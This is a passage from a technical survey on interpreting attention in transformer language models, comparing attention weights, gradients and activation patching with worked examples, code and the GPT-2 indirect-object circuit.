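| Mistral | 57.5 | 47.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 | 40.5 | 84.6 | 70.2 |

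On the short texts, attention beat the gradient in all seven models, the opposite of what one might expect from Serrano and Smith's results. But three of the attention win rates were below 54%, hardly better than chance. The other tasks were less one-sided. On e-SNLI, Llama 3.1 had a win rate of 97.2% with the gradient and 85.2% with attention.

The win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 settings (seven models, four tasks and two methods). The gradient method was used in 14 of those 18. In several SST-2 sentences, it selected the opening "a" but not adjectives such as "gorgeous". One possible reason is that every later position in these models can attend to an early token, so the token's gradient adds up effects from many paths.

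Basu and Chakraborty call these 18 settings "anti-faithful", but half of them have win rates between 45% and 50%, a shortfall that may be little more than chance. Only two are below 40%. A tie also counts as a loss, so on very short texts even a random explanation would score below 50%. For example, if an explanation kept one of a text's five tokens, a random selection would pick the same token a fifth of the time, so guessing would have an expected win rate of at most 40%.

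The result also depends on what replaces the missing words. Deletion leaves a fragment that the model would rarely have seen in training. Basu and Chakraborty instead fill the gaps with passages from other examples, after filtering out words that give away a label. On e-SNLI with Llama 3.2, this reduced attention's win rate from 86.4% to 42.6% while the gradient's stayed at about 83%, so the gradient looks better than attention only with infilling.

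Deletion and infilling differed by a median of 1.7 percentage points across 21 comparisons for attention on the shorter texts. With Qwen on e-SNLI, deletion gave 77.3% and infilling 77.5%. On the long IMDb reviews, infilling often gave the higher figure. For attention in Llama 3.2, it gave 91.8%, compared with 71.3% for deletion. Neither procedure is neutral, since deletion destroys the sentence and infilling adds material that may influence the answer. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap between them as a sign of uncertainty.

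Changing the prompt can matter as much. On e-SNLI, the gradient's win rate for GPT-2 ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across three prompts. GPT-2 answered only 31% to 34% of these questions correctly, about the same as random guessing among three labels. Its predictions may have had little to do with the sentences, which makes them a poor basis for comparing explanation methods, even though an explanation can be faithful to a wrong answer.

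The study is also relevant to the advice to check explanations against human intuition. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, Basu and Chakraborty compared the words each method selected with those that people had marked as reasons on e-SNLI. For both methods, the overlap had almost no correlation with the win rate (below 0.04 in absolute value). On this task, at least, matching human choices did not indicate that an explanation was faithful.

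The choice of scores being compared affects how far these results settle the dispute. The attention score is an average over all layers and heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, one head that determines the answer contributes about a thousandth of that average, and many of the others may be attending to a sink. A low win rate is therefore evidence against ranking tokens by this average, but only weak evidence about the attention pattern of any particular head.

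The gradient score is harder to interpret, because Basu and Chakraborty don't specify whether they take the gradient's length, multiply it by the input or keep its sign. The choice can reverse a ranking, and a different one might not select the opening "a". They also left out integrated gradients for the larger models to save memory. Their finding that attention beats the gradient on short reviews therefore applies only to one way of averaging attention weights and one unspecified gradient score. It doesn't establish that attention explains these models better than saliency does.

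## What only an intervention can show

Deleting words from a prompt changes everything the model computes from them. To isolate what one attention head gets from one position, researchers have to intervene inside the model.

Neither a recorded weight nor a derivative can replace such an experiment. The weight of 0.80 on the example head's start token describes one run. It doesn't show what the head would have read without that token, or how $y$ would have changed. A derivative gives the slope at the recorded values, but the slope may differ nearby. Suppose a neuron in a later layer takes the example head's $y$ and computes $\max(0, y - 0.5)$. At $y = 0.35$ the neuron's output is 0, and so is the derivative of that output with respect to every weight and score in the head. Blocking the head from reading the start token raises $y$ to 1.75 and the neuron's output to 1.25. Someone who knew the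 whole function could work this out on paper, but that would be carrying out the intervention by hand.

### What each intervention changes

Interventions differ in what the researcher overwrites and in what the model then recomputes, so each answers a different question.

| Intervention | What changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing a weight | One $s_j$ becomes 0 and the others stay the same | How much did the head add to $y$ from position $j$? |
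| Attention knockout | One score becomes minus infinity and the softmax runs again | What if the head couldn't read position $j$? |
| Replacing a pattern | The weights come from another prompt, or become equal | Did it matter where the head read? |
| Freezing a pattern | The weights keep their recorded values while something earlier changes | Did the earlier change act by redirecting the head? |
| Patching a value | One value vector comes from another prompt | Did it matter what the head copied from position $j$? |
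| Patching a head output | The vector $o$ comes from another prompt | Did anything that the head wrote here matter? |
| Patching the residual stream | The whole vector at one position and layer comes from another prompt | Did anything that this position held at this layer matter? |

Most of these need a second prompt. Suppose that on the second prompt, token C has a score of ln 6 instead of 0 and a value effect of 5 instead of 4, while the query and the other positions stay the same. The exponentials are then 16, 3 and 6, the weights are 0.64, 0.12 and 0.24, and $y$ is 0.12 × 1 + 0.24 × 5 = 1.32. Importing different parts of that run into the original one gives different answers:

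| Imported from the second prompt | New $y$ | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Token C's value | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| The row of attention weights | 1.08 | +0.73 |
| The head's output | 1.32 | +0.97 |
| Token C's residual stream | 1.32 | +0.97 |
| Token C's residual stream, with the pattern frozen | 0.40 | +0.05 |

Patching the head's output shows that the head matters, but not which position it read from. Patching the residual stream identifies the position, but in a real model every later head and MLP can respond to the new vector, so this patch wouldn't identify the head. Freezing the attention pattern removes nearly all of the effect here, so token C acted mainly by attracting more attention.

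### Zeroing a weight and blocking a position

The two interventions on a single weight take a few lines each. This code uses the model, prompt and two candidate tokens from the gradient example:

```python
layer, head, source = 5, 3, 0
prefix = f"blocks.{layer}.attn."

def knock_out(scores, hook):
    scores = scores.clone()
    scores[..., head, -1, source] = float("-inf")
    return scores

def zero_weight(pattern, hook):
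    pattern = pattern.clone()
    pattern[..., head, -1, source] = 0.0
    return pattern

def logit_diff(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, good] - logits[0, -1, bad]).item()

with torch.no_grad():
    base = logit_diff(bridge(tokens))
    for name, fn in [("hook_attn_scores", knock_out),
                     ("hook_pattern", zero_weight)]:
        logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[(prefix + name, fn)])
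        print(fn.__name__, logit_diff(logits) - base)
```

The only important difference between `knock_out` and `zero_weight` is the hook point. `knock_out` acts before the softmax, which then redistributes the blocked position's weight among the others. `zero_weight` acts after the softmax, so the weight is removed without being redistributed. Both functions change only the last query position. Earlier positions can still attend to the source position and pass its information on, so cutting every route requires blocking more rows and layers. Blocking every position that a query can attend to produces an error value (NaN), because the softmax then divides zero by zero.

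On the example head, the two interventions change $y$ as follows:

| | Start token | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the weight | 0 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Attention knockout | +1.40 | −0.11 | −0.19 |

The first row lists the contributions with their signs reversed, and the second repeats the earlier leave-one-out result. Blocking the start token has the largest effect, although the token adds nothing to $y$, because its weight passes to tokens B and C. The two interventions nearly agree for B and C because these tokens have little weight to pass on.

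In general, blocking position $j$ removes its contribution and divides the remaining weights by $1 - s_j$, so the change in $y$ is

$$\frac{y - s_j g_j}{1 - s_j} - y = \frac{s_j (y - g_j)}{1 - s_j} = -\frac{1}{1 - s_j} \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

For the start token this is 0.28 / 0.20 = 1.40. In a single head with a linear readout, dividing the derivative with respect to the score by $1 - s_j$ therefore predicts the effect of a knockout exactly. The division also corrects for a saturated softmax, because $1 - s_j$ is then tiny. But the formula covers only one position in one head, and it fails when later layers respond non-linearly, as the neuron above does.

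Zeroing suits questions about what the head wrote, and knockout those about what it was able to read. A paper that reports the effect of "removing attention" to a token should specify which it used, because for an attention sink one intervention can show no effect while the other shows the largest effect.

### Attention and patching in two small models

In small models trained for a single task, researchers can compare attention weights with interventions at every position or layer. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained two-layer transformers to classify elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations, by whether their rank is 0 or 1. The rank determines whether a curve has finitely or infinitely many rational solutions. The models received each curve as a sequence of 128 numbers, called its Frobenius traces, and gave their answer at a special classification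 token. The traces at prime positions determine all the others. The models classified over 99% of the curves correctly.

Attention reflected this arithmetic. Across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads gave more weight to prime positions than to composite ones. Konda then took one representative model and patched the residual stream at single positions, importing vectors from a rank-0 curve into the run on a rank-1 curve. The effect is the share of the logit difference between the two runs that the patch restores, averaged over 200 pairs. These are some of the results for the first layer, beside the average attention weights of one head:

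| Position | Patch effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Prime 31 ranks first by patching, although the head hardly attends to it. Prime 11 has the largest attention weight in the table, but patching it has almost no effect. Konda treats this as another case of what Jain and Wallace found.

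The comparison is uneven, however, because the weights come from one of the four heads in the first layer, whereas a patch on the residual stream changes what every later component can read from that position. Another head might read prime 31. The effect of a patch also depends on how much the two curves differ at that position, which attention weights don't measure. Knocking out positions 11 and 31 in that one head would test its weights more directly.

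The patches may also give the wrong ranking. Konda found that the neuron that best separates the two classes weights the primes in almost the same order as a known formula, the Mestre–Nagao sum (rank correlation 0.997). The sum gives prime $p$ a weight proportional to $\log p / p$, so 11 should count about twice as much as 31. Redundancy may explain the weak effect at 11. The traces at ten other positions in the sequence (22, 33, 44 and so on) depend on the trace at 11, but only three depend on the trace at 31. A patch at position 11 leaves all ten unchanged, so the model may still recover the original information from them.

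The broader conclusion from the attention patterns holds up better. Seven of the ten positions with the largest patch effects are primes, although primes make up only about a quarter of the sequence.

Attention and patching agreed in another set of small models. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers with two layers and one head per layer. The training sequences consisted of groups of three symbols, representing a cause and two of its effects in random order. To predict a missing cause, the model had to weigh the evidence from the preceding effects.

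In each model, one layer had sparse attention, concentrated on a few positions, and the other had attention closer to uniform. The researchers ran each model on two sequences that differed in the last token, then patched one layer's attention output at that token from the second run into the first. In the 31 models where the first layer was sparse, patching it recovered a large share of the difference between the two runs' logits, while patching the second layer recovered almost nothing. In the other 14 models, the second layer was sparse and the result was reversed. Patching both layers recovered no more than patching the sparse one alone.

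Here the attention pattern identified the causal layer in every model. But the patches replaced the output of attention, not the weights. The pattern in the sparse layer depended only on position, not on which symbols the model read, so the value vectors must have carried the evidence. Patching only the connection that carries the residual stream past the attention layer recovered 0.469 of the difference, and no attention pattern includes that connection. Choosing between two layers is also much easier than ranking 128 positions, which may explain why attention succeeded here and failed on the details of the elliptic curves.

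### Redirecting attention in language models

In those two studies, the model still computed the attention weights itself. Other researchers have changed the weights directly. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) starts from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry context across a sentence. If they do so by receiving attention, giving them more of it should help. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer.

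With a constant of 2, the average weight on such tokens rose by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement in their use of context. OPT-1.3B gained up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 points at longer ones, and these changes roughly cancelled out. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two runs.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive". They also found that inserting commas at clause boundaries damaged later predictions less than inserting random words did. They suggest that function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions, and that inserting a comma can add to this computation but increasing an attention weight can't. However, they inserted the random words at random positions, so some of the commas' advantage may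 come from their placement.

The lack of improvement is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, which on the example head would raise token B's weight from 0.15 to 0.57. A rise of 16% to 24% is modest by comparison. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the rise only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Training has presumably already adjusted the scores to suit the model's predictions, so pushing all heads in the same direction could easily help some and harm others. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that average attention controls how much the model uses context, but it doesn't show that the weights of a particular head have no effect.

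Katzy and colleagues set to zero the output of the attention heads in StarCoder2 that most influenced their classifier of correct and incorrect completions. For each task, they tested 1,000 completions that the model had originally got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. The best result was on predicting line endings, with a net gain of 271 correct completions out of 2,000, which matches the 13.6% improvement they report. Because they chose the completions so that half were wrong, the gain on ordinary code could be quite different.

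The gains came from removing heads whose patterns the classifier associated with correct answers, as well as heads whose patterns it associated with wrong ones. The classifier did help find influential heads, since removing random heads produced only a gradual decline. But its associations didn't predict whether a head helped or harmed performance, an error that observation alone can't expose.

Setting a head's output to zero also removes what the head writes when idle. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a gentler intervention they call attention sinking. It lets the current token attend only to itself and to the first token, where many heads put most of their weight anyway. This amounts to attention knockout at all other positions. If the current token is token C, as it would be for the example head in a real model, sinking blocks only token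 B and lowers $y$ from 0.35 to 0.235.

Zhou and colleagues studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models often answered as if "not" were missing, although their logits almost always moved in the right direction when it was added. The researchers suspected attention heads in later layers of overriding a correct calculation, so they sank every head from a chosen layer to the last. The percentage of negated prompts on which the model preferred the correct answer rose in all six models:

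| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5 | 67.8 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2 | 65.9 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7 | 66.1 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7 | 64.2 |

The test compares two answers, so damage alone would move the model towards 50%. The increase to 68% therefore supports the explanation that some late heads were promoting the wrong answer. The gains are somewhat overstated, because each model's best starting layer was chosen on the same prompts used to measure them.

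When the researchers sank heads in Llama-3.1 a few layers at a time, sinking those around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy, while sinking those around layer 17 increased it. The heads around layer 14 were helping the model process "not", and those around layer 17 were interfering with this. Attention weights could show that heads in both groups read from earlier words, but not that their effects were opposite.

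### Holding attention patterns fixed

A patch can affect the output by changing what later heads copy or by changing where they read. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) separated these two routes across 78 tasks and six language models with up to one billion parameters. Each task used pairs of prompts that called for different answers, such as a positive and a negative film review. The researchers copied the whole residual-stream vector at one location from the second prompt into the run on the first, then measured the change in the log odds of the two answers. They repeated the patch with every later attention pattern frozen at its values from the unpatched run.

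Freezing the attention weights at their values from the original run preserved 0.90 of the effect, summed over 18,221 locations. Most of the imported information therefore reached the output through later heads that read from the same positions as before but copied different content.

This result means that *changes* in the attention patterns contributed little, not that the patterns are unimportant. The frozen patterns still determined which positions could pass on the imported vectors. The result may also depend on the tasks, since paired prompts often have the same structure and a head can work the same way on both without moving its attention. In the example with the second prompt above, where the imported vector attracts more attention, freezing the patterns kept only 0.05 of 0.97. The figure of 0.90 is a ratio of totals, and individual locations can differ from it widely.

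Tanyel and Ayvaz got a different result when they patched only part of the vector. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in the residual stream so that copying the vector's component along it makes the model give the second prompt's answer. At most locations, copying this component changed the output more than copying the whole vector did. In one film review, patching the whole vector at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 0.09 of the total effect of switching prompts, whereas patching only the component along the trained direction produced 0.86.

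Freezing the attention patterns removed 0.58 of this excess across all locations, and nearly all of it at that verb. The patch had largely created the verb's effect by making later heads attend to the verb much more than they did in the unpatched run. An experimenter who saw only the 0.86 might therefore overestimate how much the model relies on the verb at that layer. Recording the attention patterns during a patched run is an easy way to check for this.

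### Unnatural activations

That example illustrates a common objection to interventions, which is that they can put a model into states it would never reach by itself, and its response to such a state may reveal little about normal operation. Zeroing the example head's weight on the start token leaves weights that sum to 0.20, which a softmax can't produce. Patching one position of an elliptic curve's sequence can break its arithmetic relation to the other positions, leaving a mixture that no curve could produce.

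Patching in activations from a real run reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Pythia-410m, patching whole vectors at the adjective and verb of a film review produced about 120% of the total effect at two layers. The mixture of two runs moved the output further than the complete second prompt did, even though every vector came from a real run and no training was involved.

One reply is to choose milder replacements. Zhou and colleagues defend sinking by noting that the last token already gave 64% to 80% of its attention to itself and the first token, averaged over all heads. This defense is reasonable for a typical head, but the heads that matter most for a task probably attend elsewhere.

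Another reply is to compare each intervention with a reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz used a patch of the whole vector as the reference, because it transfers only what the model computed at that location. They also changed the goal of DAS, training the direction to match the total effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. Just before the output, where patching the whole vector reproduces the total effect exactly, the original goal gave typical effects of 1.6 to 3 times that amount, depending on the model. With the new goal, the typical error was 3%, so most of the excess came from how the direction had been trained.

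### The choice of comparison prompt

Patching measures a difference between two prompts, so it can't detect anything they share. If token C had the same value vector on both prompts, patching its value would change nothing, even though C contributes 0.20 to $y$. Swapping one city for another can show where a model processes the city's identity, but not which components detect that the question is about cities.

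Patching can also add information from the second prompt. In the negation study, Zhou and colleagues imported attention outputs from a prompt without "not" and checked whether the answer changed. A change could mean that the patch had removed information about the negation, or equally that it had added information favouring the other answer. They therefore repeated the test with sinking, which needs no second prompt, and identified the same middle layers. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

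When a second prompt is needed, it should differ from the first only in the feature under study. Several tasks that Tanyel and Ayvaz took from an existing benchmark changed both the noun and its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". They built some new pairs that changed only the number and others that changed only the noun. Changing only the noun had no effect on average, so it couldn't explain the results. The new pairs still couldn't separate the meaning of the plural from its spelling, because no prompt can isolate every feature.

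### Compensation

Removing a component will make it look unimportant if other parts of the model compensate for the loss. Attention self-repair compensates within a head, and backup heads compensate across heads. Experiments by Katzy and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in StarCoder2, where all correct answers disappeared once the researchers removed enough heads. For string literals in the smallest model, which has 720 heads, the threshold was 100 or 200 heads, depending on how the researchers selected them. They propose that several circuits compete to produce the answer, and that accuracy collapses when the last one fails. They have not tested this, and accuracy may instead collapse because zeroing hundreds of heads produces activations too unusual for the remaining layers to use.

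Two procedures help researchers account for compensation. They can remove several suspected substitutes together, as Zhou and colleagues did by patching neighbouring layers as a group. They can also freeze later components so that these can't adapt, which measures the removed component's direct effect. The total effect includes that adaptation, so both measures are valid but describe different things. If a head has a large direct effect and a small total effect, it was contributing to the output, but later components largely compensated when it was removed.

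### Effects that don't add up

The effects of separate interventions need not add up to the effect of making them together, although people often read a list of patching results as shares of a whole. On the example head, blocking the start token changes $y$ by +1.40 and blocking token B changes it by −0.11, which sum to +1.29. Blocking both leaves all the weight on token C, so $y$ becomes 4, a change of +3.65. In the table for the second prompt, importing the value and the weights separately gives 0.05 and 0.73, but importing both gives 0.97. The additional 0.19 comes from the larger weight multiplying the larger value, which happens only when both are imported.

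Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of patching a vector's perpendicular parts sum to the effect of patching the whole vector, apart from curvature terms that are negligible for small changes. Even then, one part can have a larger effect than the whole if another part has a negative effect. Suppose the second prompt changes the vector by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and the output has the gradient $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole vector changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta = 1$. Patching only the component along a unit direction $d$ changes it by $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$, which is 1.207 for the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ and −0.207 for the direction perpendicular to it. The first direction has a larger effect than the whole vector only because it leaves out the part with the negative effect, not because it represents the concept better.

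Each result is best read as the effect of one change made alone, so combinations need their own tests when the total effect matters. One such combination is patching all positions of one layer. If the two prompts have the same length and their positions correspond, this must reproduce the second prompt's output exactly, because the later layers receive the same input as in the second run. A patch that fails this check contains a bug, such as a misplaced index or a leftover hook.

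## One task in GPT-2 small read by weights, gradients and patching

Researchers have applied all of these measures to one behaviour of GPT-2 small, so we can compare them on a real model. After the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The output quantity $y$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

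In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues gave the first detailed account of how the model does this. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, $y$ averaged 3.56, and the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model. The gap probably comes from the scoring, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank a word such as "the" above both.

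Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads that finds the names in the text, discards the repeated one and outputs the one that remains. Later work has revised parts of this account, including the explanation of the heads that make the right answer less likely.

### Where the heads read

The prediction comes from the last position, so the last row of each attention pattern is the natural place to start. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) attend strongly to "Mary" from that position. Their average weight on the indirect object is 0.59. Wang and colleagues call them name movers because they copy the name they attend to.

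Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are the negative name movers, which lower the logit of "Mary". Like the name movers, they attend to the indirect object, so a heatmap gives no reason to treat the two kinds of head differently. Wang and colleagues report no average attention weight for 10.7 and 11.10, but TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that retraces much of the study, plots the patterns and shows both kinds of head attending to the same name.

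For a head whose effect is already known, the attention weight is still a good guide to the size of that effect on a given prompt. Across 500 sentences, the more a name mover head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

### What the heads write

Direct logit attribution supplies the sign that attention weights lack. It takes the vector $o_h$ that head $h$ adds to the residual stream at the last position and projects it onto the readout direction $u$:

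$$y_h = \frac{o_h \cdot u}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the divisor of the final normalisation, held at its recorded value. The formula sums the contributions $s_j g_j$ over the head's source positions, now measured in a full model. The calculation needs one forward pass and no backward pass, because fixing $\sigma$ makes the path from the head to the logits linear.

This code prints each head's weight on "Mary" beside its direct effect. It uses the older HookedTransformer interface:

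```python
import torch
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
tokens = model.to_tokens(
    "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to")
mary = model.to_single_token(" Mary")
john = model.to_single_token(" John")

with torch.no_grad():
    _, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
    written = cache.stack_head_results(layer=-1, pos_slice=-1)
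    written = cache.apply_ln_to_stack(written, layer=-1, pos_slice=-1)
    u = model.W_U[:, mary] - model.W_U[:, john]
    for layer, head in [(9, 6), (9, 9), (10, 0), (10, 7), (11, 10)]:
        weight = cache["pattern", layer][0, head, -1, 2]   # Mary is token 2
        effect = written[12 * layer + head, 0] @ u
        print(f"{layer}.{head}", weight.item(), effect.item())
```

The TransformerLens demo does this for eight prompts, on which $y$ averages 3.55. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 greatly raise $y$, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 greatly lower it. Head 10.7 has a direct effect of about −1.9, which multiplies the odds of the wrong name over the right one by about seven ($\ln 7 \approx 1.9$). Overall, attention layer 9 supplies nearly all of the preference for the right name, and attention layers 10 and 11 reduce it.

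The eight prompts form four pairs, and the two names swap roles within each pair. GPT-2 favours some names regardless of the sentence. For example, a constant in the final layer adds about 1 to the logit of "John" relative to "Mary", and averaging over a pair cancels this constant.

To check that a head's output didn't just happen to align with the right name on these sentences, Wang and colleagues simulated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they repeated the test for the negative heads with the sign of the output reversed, the figure was 98%, compared with an average of 12%, so the two kinds of head differ in their OV circuits.

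### Why a head would lower the right answer

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general function. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it raises the probability of "war".

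In the Mary and John sentence, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream at the last position. Head 10.7 comes later, so its query contains that prediction and matches the key at "Mary". The head lowers the logit of "Mary", but not by enough to change the answer. Its high attention weight is therefore largely a response to the name movers, and a heatmap of the two weights side by side does not show this order.

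McDougall and colleagues tested the explanation on the head's matrices. For 84.7% of the words and word pieces in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token one of the ten whose logits fall most. In a simplified test of the QK circuit, they found that for 95.7% of the vocabulary, a query that predicts a token matches that token's key better than any other key.

They then removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved. What remained preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect. This figure isn't decisive, because it fell to 45% when they measured absolute changes in the model's loss instead, and parts of the same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads. The explanation of what makes 10.7 attend is also incomplete, since calculating its attention using only the predicted tokens'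 own directions in the residual stream recovered just 25% of the effect.

Even so, the study shows that "negative name mover" was too narrow a label. The head suppresses repeated words in general, and on average this improves the model's predictions. It looks harmful in this task because the correct answer is always a name that appeared earlier in the sentence.

### Heads that act on other heads

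Direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it misses heads that work by changing later heads. Activation patching can find these. The usual altered prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. On the eight demo prompts, this moves $y$ from 3.55 to −3.55. Each patch from the original run into the altered one restores some share of the 7.10 difference.

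Patching the residual stream at each layer and position shows that only the vector at the second name matters in the early layers. In layers 7 and 8, the information moves to the last position, and from then on only that position matters. The vectors at the words in between have almost no effect.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the move to four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. This method replaces a head's output with its output from another run, but only where it feeds into chosen receivers, in this case the queries of the name movers. The other heads keep their recorded outputs, so they can't pass the change on. Patching all four heads this way shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The four heads normally prevent this shift, so Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

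From the last position, these heads give an average weight of 0.51 to the second "John". A reader of the heatmap would conclude that they copy the name. To check, Wang and colleagues imported the heads' outputs from sentences with other names or a different name order. The results fit a simple formula, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

$$y \approx 2.31 \, p + 0.99 \, t.$$

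The variable $p$ is 1 if the imported output points to the correct position of the first "John" and −1 if it points to the other name's position. The variable $t$ is 1 if the output identifies the right name as the repeated one, 0 if it identifies an unrelated name and −1 if it identifies the wrong one. The position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. Earlier heads had already written the position information at the second "John", and the attention pattern shows only where the S-inhibition heads read it.

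### Estimated and exact patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, compared the gradient estimate with exact patching on this task. The two agreed well for small activations and poorly for large ones:

| Activation patched | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Poor |
| Output of the first MLP | Poor |
| Outputs of other MLPs and attention layers | Good |
| Outputs of single heads | Good |
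| Queries, keys, values and attention patterns | Good |

These are judgements from scatter plots, so they don't give a precise error rate. The estimates were good enough to recover the outline of the circuit.

The failure on the residual stream surprised Nanda, who had expected the estimate to be nearly perfect close to the output, where little computation remains. The cause is the final normalisation. Suppose the last residual-stream vectors of the two runs have the same length and a cosine similarity of $c$. If $y$ is the altered run's logit difference and $y'$ the original's, exact patching changes the output by $y' - y$. Differentiating through the normalisation gives

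$$\hat{I} = y' - c\,y$$

instead. With $y = -3.55$, $y' = 3.55$ and $c = 0.6$, the estimate is 5.68, or 20% too low, even though only a division and a linear map separate the vector from the logits. A single head changes the vector much less, so the error is smaller.

The first MLP needs a different explanation. In GPT-2 small, later layers use its output much like a token's embedding. Embeddings represent separate vocabulary entries, so there is little reason to expect the model to respond linearly as this output moves from one name's value to another's.

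Attribution patching works well for queries and keys here, which seems to conflict with Kramár and colleagues' finding that it often misses them. That finding led to the correction in AtP\*. Attribution patching may work on this task because the softmax isn't saturated. At the name movers' average weight of 0.59, the softmax's slope is 0.59 × 0.41 ≈ 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. Nanda expects the estimate to fail when a crucial weight starts very close to zero or one, so a good result on this task doesn't guarantee one elsewhere.

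Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) report in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that edge attribution patching, applied to connections between components, found better circuits than existing automated methods, which relied on exact patching.

Exact patching can also mislead on symmetrical prompts like these, because a patch that only destroys the information about the names would bring $y$ from −3.55 to about 0, which counts as recovering 50% of the difference. Nanda points out that setting all the logits to zero gives the same score. A recovery of 50% is therefore weak evidence that a component carries the right name, and it helps to check whether the logit of "Mary" rose.

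### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that seem to copy the answer to the output. The logit difference fell by just 5%, even though losing these heads should have ruined the prediction. To remove the heads, the researchers replaced each one's output with its average over sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average preserves whatever the head always writes, such as a signal that some name comes next, and removes only what depends on the particular names.

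Wang and colleagues measured the direct effects again after the knockout and found that other heads had taken over. They selected eight that now had a substantial influence and named them backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of these already behaved much like weaker name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names, one favoured the first "John", and one followed the subject of the sentence. The group's boundary is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on a 2% cut-off for effect size. The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the size of the whole circuit as 28 heads, not 26.

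The negative heads also compensated. Without the name movers, earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect across all the later heads and attributed 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads. Backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so without the name movers they attend to it more and raise its logit.

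The 5% therefore greatly understates how much the name movers contribute in an intact model. Direct logit attribution measures their contribution better, although it involves no intervention.

Nanda draws a related distinction between necessary and sufficient components. Knocking out a head tests whether the model needs it. Copying the head's output into a run that would otherwise give the wrong answer tests whether the head is sufficient to restore the right one. If either of two heads can do the same job, knocking out one can leave the answer unchanged, while copying in the output of either one restores the right answer.

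The linear estimate from gradients tends to flag backup heads as important, while exact patching assigns them little effect. The results differ because the heads' attention changes sharply partway between the two runs, but on this task the changes cancel out over the full step. Nanda considers the linear estimate's error useful because it points to heads that a single exact patch would miss.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training. Dropout can't fully explain compensation in general, since McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which were trained without it.

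### How complete the circuit is

The circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference when every other head was knocked out. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came even closer to the full model, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit includes every head that matters.

Wang and colleagues looked for missing parts by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should respond similarly. They did for random sets of heads and for whole groups, such as all the name movers. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model must have other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

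*Some lessons learned from studying indirect object* reports a later test by one of the study's authors using causal scrubbing, which replaces every activation that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with one from another input. The logit difference fell to 50% of its original value, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points, so the result varied widely from one sentence to the next.

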